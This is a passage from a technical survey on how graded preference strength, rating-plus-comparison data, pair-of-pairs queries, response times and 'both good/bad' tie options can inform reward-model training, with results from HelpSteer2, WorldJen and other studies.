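Here d is the reward of the chosen answer minus that of the rejected one, and m is 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better". With a margin of 3, the chosen answer's reward has to be 3 higher than the rejected one's to get the same loss that a pair with equal rewards gets without a margin. A weight of 3 has the same effect as including the pair three times.

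The two losses can rank answers differently. Suppose 60 percent of labelers call A slightly better and 40 percent call B much better. Without grades, the model scores A 0.41 above B (see Section 7). The margin loss still puts A ahead by 0.40, because a margin doesn't let one label outweigh several others. The weighted loss puts B ahead by 0.69, because 40 percent with a weight of 3 outweighs 60 percent with a weight of 1.

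When labelers are unanimous, margins have a larger effect than weights. If training adjusts the reward difference d directly and runs for a long time, the margin loss makes d about 2 larger for a "much better" pair than for a "slightly better" one, while the weighted loss makes it only about 1.1 (ln 3) larger.

Both methods rely on the developer's choice of 1, 2 and 3, and there is little evidence that the steps between grades are equal. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* tested the grades in HelpSteer3, a large set of human comparisons of chatbot answers. The researchers hid one labeler's judgment and looked at pairs on which all the other labelers chose the same winner. The hidden labeler agreed 96.4 percent of the time when the others' average grade was 1.5 or less, and every time when it was higher. Grades therefore give some information about how clear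 a preference is, but this test can't separate "better" from "much better", because the hidden labeler always agreed in both cases.

People may also repeat strong preferences more reliably than weak ones. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people who judged pairs of answers a second time chose the same answer in 34 of the 46 cases they had first graded "much better" (74%) and in 17 of the 29 they had graded "slightly better" (59%). With so few cases, the difference could be due to chance.

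A slider extends grading by letting people mark any strength of preference between two extremes. *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* describes a 2022 user study in which people taught a robot what they wanted, either with a slider or with plain comparisons. The robot's rewards did not differ reliably between the two methods, and users found the comparisons slightly but consistently easier.

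### Grades as shares of people

Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, suggest defining each grade for labelers as the percentage of people who would prefer that answer, such as 75 percent for "slightly better". Each grade becomes a number z between 0 and 1, which replaces the share of labelers, p, in the loss from Section 9. A tie (z = 0.5) therefore pulls the reward difference d towards 0, and "slightly better" (z = 0.75) pulls it towards 1.1. This lets a single label set a finite target for d, which a plain comparison can't do.

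The theory assumes that grades are right on average, so if 80 percent of people prefer A, the average z for that pair must be 0.8. With yes-or-no labels, this holds when 80 percent of the labels are 1 and 20 percent are 0. If labelers can also call a tie, scored as 0.5, it holds when 60 percent choose A and 40 percent call a tie, and the variance of a single label falls from 0.16 to 0.06. Liu and colleagues prove that, under this assumption, finer grades leave the expected loss unchanged and make a model less prone to fitting noise.

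Finer labels improved the accuracy of two small reward models on RewardBench, but all the labels came from a large reward model rather than from people.

| Labels used in training | Llama model (1 billion parameters) | Gemma model (2 billion parameters) |
|---|---|---|
| Two levels | 76.7% | 82.4% |
| Three levels | 80.2% | 85.8% |
| Five levels | 81.0% | 85.8% |
| Exact probability | 81.9% | 87.0% |

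Adding a tie option produced most of the gain. But in a second experiment with a fixed number of pairs, replacing some clear preferences with ties had small and inconsistent effects. The labels were also simulated to satisfy the theory's assumption, which human grades may not do. Xu, Zhang and Wang (2025), in *When Less Is More*, argue that yes-or-no feedback can recover a ranking better than graded comparisons.

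Even if labelers follow the instruction perfectly, the grades measure agreement rather than importance, so the spelling pair from Section 7 should still get a higher grade than the medical pair. The method addresses the shortage of labels per pair, also described in Section 7, but not how much one prompt should count relative to another.

According to Liu and colleagues, Meta collected four grades of preference strength for Llama 3, then merged the top two and discarded pairs with the lower two. Cohere's *Command A* (2025), a report on a language model for businesses, describes a reward model trained on targets based partly on preference strength. Cohere gave its most trusted pairs a z of 0.999 and its most trusted ties 0.5. A target of 0.999 corresponds to a reward difference of 6.9, which limits the endless growth described in Section 9. But every trusted pair gets the same target, however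 much the difference matters.

### Ratings and comparisons of the same answers

Studies of reward models had rarely tested ratings against comparisons on the same answers. For HelpSteer2-Preference, Wang and colleagues had three to five annotators judge each pair. Annotators first gave both answers a whole number from 0 to 4 for qualities such as helpfulness, then chose one of six graded preferences or said neither answer was valid. They had already read both answers, so the comparison added little reading.

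The graded preferences largely matched the differences in helpfulness ratings, with a correlation of 0.90, though annotators who had just rated both answers had reason to stay consistent. Comparisons still added detail. When two answers had the same helpfulness rating, the annotators' combined judgment favored one of them 45.5 percent of the time.

Wang and colleagues measured agreement on the grades with a version of Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement and penalizes large disagreements most. It was a modest 0.49 for the raw preferences. Keeping only the three most similar judgments of each pair, and dropping pairs on which even those were far apart, raised it to 0.84. Also dropping pairs whose average rounded to a tie raised it to 0.88, compared with 0.79 for the helpfulness ratings. That difference doesn't show that comparisons are more reliable than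 ratings, because selecting similar judgments raises agreement in any format and dropping near-ties removes the hardest pairs.

The researchers then trained reward models with 70 billion parameters on each kind of data. A model trained with a squared-error loss on the helpfulness ratings scored 93.0 percent on RewardBench. The table shows the models trained on comparisons.

| Loss | Comparisons only | Ratings first, then comparisons |
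|---|---|---|
| Plain Bradley-Terry | 91.5% | 92.7% |
| With a margin | 91.5% | 93.0% |
| Weighted by grade | 92.7% | 93.7% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that the data format matters little as long as training uses the strength of the preferences. They recommend training on ratings first, then continuing on comparisons with the weighted loss. Moving the network's parameters further in the direction they changed between those two stages raised accuracy again, to 94.1 percent.

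With 2,985 test pairs, each figure is uncertain by about half a point, so the best single-format models are effectively tied and the gain from combining them is small. RewardBench checks only which answer scores higher, so the results suggest that grades help a model learn the order but don't show whether its reward differences are the right size.

The advantage of weighting was hard to detect in finished chatbots. The researchers trained three chatbots with direct preference optimization, one with each of the plain, margin and weighted losses. The chatbots scored 52.8, 52.6 and 52.9 respectively on the Arena-Hard benchmark, with a margin of error of about three points.

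The recommended combination also loses the fixed scale that the ratings supplied. The ratings-trained model's scores usually fall between 0 and 4, and each level has a meaning, such as "mostly helpful". The combined model's rewards on RewardBench ranged from −33.5 to 2.7, and can be interpreted only by comparing them with rewards for other answers to the same prompt. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend the ratings-trained model for selecting answers above a fixed score and the combined model for reinforcement learning. High-agreement ratings can serve as anchors to put comparisons back on a scale, as in the painting study in Section 6.

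### Comparing two pairs

Feng, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing Comparisons*, avoid grades altogether with what they call a distinguishability query. The labeler sees two pairs, says which pair is easier to tell apart, and then picks the better item in that pair only. If "easier" means a larger difference, a choice of A and B over C and D shows that

|q(A) − q(B)| > |q(C) − q(D)|

Plain comparisons leave out how the differences between items compare in size. In Section 7, comparisons of A, B and C came out the same whether their qualities were 1, 2 and 3 or 1, 2 and 100. Asking whether B and C are easier to tell apart than A and B distinguishes the two cases. With enough items, the order of the differences can closely determine their relative sizes.

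Differences in spread between labelers cancel as well. If one labeler feels every difference twice as strongly as another, both sides of the inequality double and the answer stays the same. The query also lets people skip the harder pair, where their choice would be least reliable. Feng and colleagues report faster learning from less data, especially in simulated control tasks.

The method would be more expensive for chatbot answers, because a labeler may have to read four long texts to make two choices. *ResponseRank* also points out that judging how hard a comparison is adds a separate task. A pair can also be easy to tell apart without differing in anything important. For example, labelers would probably find the spelling pair easier than the medical one.

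A company could instead ask labelers which of the two improvements matters more. Comparing improvements from different prompts would supply the missing weights between prompts, without requiring labelers to judge whether a poem is better than advice on rice. Section 4 gave some reason to think people can do this, but labelers would still have to know that the medical advice was dangerous.

### Numbers beside a reference

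RankME, a method for evaluating computer-generated text, combines magnitude estimation with side-by-side judgment. People see several texts at once, along with a reference text worth a fixed number such as 100, and score each text relative to the reference. The same scores give both the order of the texts and the size of the gaps between them.

The shared reference removes much of the difference in how severely people rate, because everyone starts from 100, but people still spread their scores differently. One person may give three texts 110, 120 and 130, while another who ranks them in the same order gives them 150, 200 and 400. People also favor round numbers and respond to the examples in the instructions (see Section 4). If every prompt has its own reference, we can't tell from the scores whether 200 on one prompt is as good as 200 on another.

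Scoring all the options together can also leave gaps in the data. In *Moving Beyond Medical Exams* (2025), mental health experts scored five possible answers to each question together. The researchers note that someone with a clear favorite may neglect the other four and give them all equally low scores. They also worried that experts used numbers differently, so they turned the scores into comparisons and fitted a model with separate parameters for each expert. The comparisons kept the order of the scores but discarded their sizes, which best-worst scaling never collects.

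### Response time

People tend to decide faster when one option is much better. In the drift-diffusion model, a standard account of such decisions in psychology, a person gathers noisy evidence until it favors one option by a set amount, a. If v is the strength of the preference, then

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−2av))

average decision time = (a/v) · (e^(2av) − 1) / (e^(2av) + 1)

Suppose a is 1. When v doubles from 2 to 4, A's win rate rises only from 98.2 to 99.97 percent, a change that would take hundreds of comparisons to detect, but the average decision time falls by almost half, from 0.48 to 0.25. Decision time could therefore reveal the size of a difference on the pairs where choices reveal least about it, and measuring it requires no extra work from the labeler.

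In practice, response time includes much more than the time spent deciding. If a labeler spends a minute reading two answers and half a second choosing, normal variation in reading time hides the signal. Cautious labelers also have a larger a and take longer over every pair. Comparing times only within one labeler's work removes some of this variation, but not the effects of long answers or interruptions. This may be why *ResponseRank* found response time uninformative in a real set of text comparisons (Section 8). Labelers also choose quickly when a difference is obvious, even if it is minor, such as a misspelled word.

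### "Both good" and "both bad"

Methods that ask only about differences cannot distinguish two good answers from two dangerous ones. The simplest remedy is to split the tie option into "both good" and "both bad". Anand, Sankar and colleagues (2026) used this format in *Preferences of a Voice-First Nation* for more than 120,000 comparisons of synthetic speech in ten Indian languages.

In this format, listeners indicate how good the recordings are only when they call a tie. Someone who picks the first recording doesn't say whether it was excellent or just less bad than the second. The Bradley-Terry model that Anand and colleagues used for their rankings doesn't represent absolute quality either.

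The wording of the instructions matters too. *Aya Model* (2024), which describes the training of a multilingual chatbot, told annotators to choose "both good" when two answers followed the guidelines about equally well and "both bad" when neither could fulfill the task. Two equally mediocre answers would apparently count as "both good".

Asking labelers a separate question after every comparison, such as whether the better answer is good enough to show a user, would give the absolute level of quality for every pair. But each labeler would answer by a personal standard, so differences in strictness would affect these answers as much as they affect absolute ratings.

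### Which differences between labelers return

The table compares the methods.

| Method | What it recovers | Added cost | Main error it brings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graded comparison | Rough size of a difference | One extra choice | People mean different things by "much better" |
| Ratings plus a comparison | Rough size and level | Two ratings, little extra reading | Severity and spread in the ratings |
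| Comparing two pairs | Order of the differences | Up to four answers to read | Obvious differences count as large ones |
| Numbers beside a reference | Size relative to the reference | A number for each answer and a reference to read | Differences in spread, round numbers |
| Response time | Rough size of a difference | None for the labeler | Reading time, caution, interruptions |
| "Both good" or "both bad" | Level of tied answers | One extra option | Severity |

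Asking raters how much better one item is than another should still cancel out their severity, as described in Section 5, but differences in how they use the grades should affect the results again. *WorldJen* (Inbasekar, Rom and Shlomovits, 2026) provides a good test. Seven people compared AI-generated videos and graded each preference as slightly, clearly or much better. Three of them judged the same 750 pairs, so differences in their grades can't come from the videos.

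| Labeler | Slightly better | Clearly better | Much better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert, a co-author of the study | 17.6% | 25.9% | 56.5% |
| Outside labeler, mathematics | 33.6% | 61.2% | 5.2% |
| Outside labeler, social sciences | 40.9% | 21.6% | 37.5% |

With weights of 1, 2 and 3, the expert's average vote would count 39 percent more than the mathematician's. Inbasekar and colleagues avoid this in their main ranking by using only the direction of each vote. The ranking still reflects differences in taste. On average, labelers agreed on 66.9 percent of pairs. The expert judged all 750 pairs twice and chose the same video both times in 89.7 percent of them.

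Even a tie option brings back some differences in how people answer. In the painting study, Zhao and colleagues found that experts called ties in 0 to 25.7 percent of comparisons, and that those who called more ties agreed less with the consensus.

Grades are still easier to correct than ratings. Labelers may disagree about where "much better" begins, but they share the same zero, the point at which neither answer is ahead. A developer therefore only needs to adjust for how strongly each labeler tends to grade, without subtracting the labeler's average. Dividing each labeler's grades by their average strength would give the expert and the mathematician equal influence. This is safe for those two because they saw the same pairs, but not for labelers whose pairs differ in importance (see Section 8).

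More elaborate models of how people answer can help when many people judge the same items. Kagrecha and colleagues had 39 people answer 1,020 questions about social attitudes, then tried to predict the spread of opinion from only a few people's answers. With five-point answers, a trained model needed about 44 percent fewer people than simple averaging to reach the same accuracy. With yes-or-no answers, it had almost no advantage. Although these were ratings of attitudes, the result suggests that graded answers contain information that simple averaging discards.

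Most preference data lack the overlapping comparisons that such corrections need. Without grades, comparisons show only how large a difference is relative to the noise on that prompt. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* proves that grades of known size can separate the difference from the noise, but only if a prompt has several graded comparisons whose sizes don't simply add up. For example, if A beats B by 1 and B beats C by 1, a grade of 2 for A over C leaves the noise undetermined, while a grade of 3 can determine it. None of the 6,765 prompts in the HelpSteer2 training data met this condition, and only 12 of 22,756 in HelpSteer3 did.
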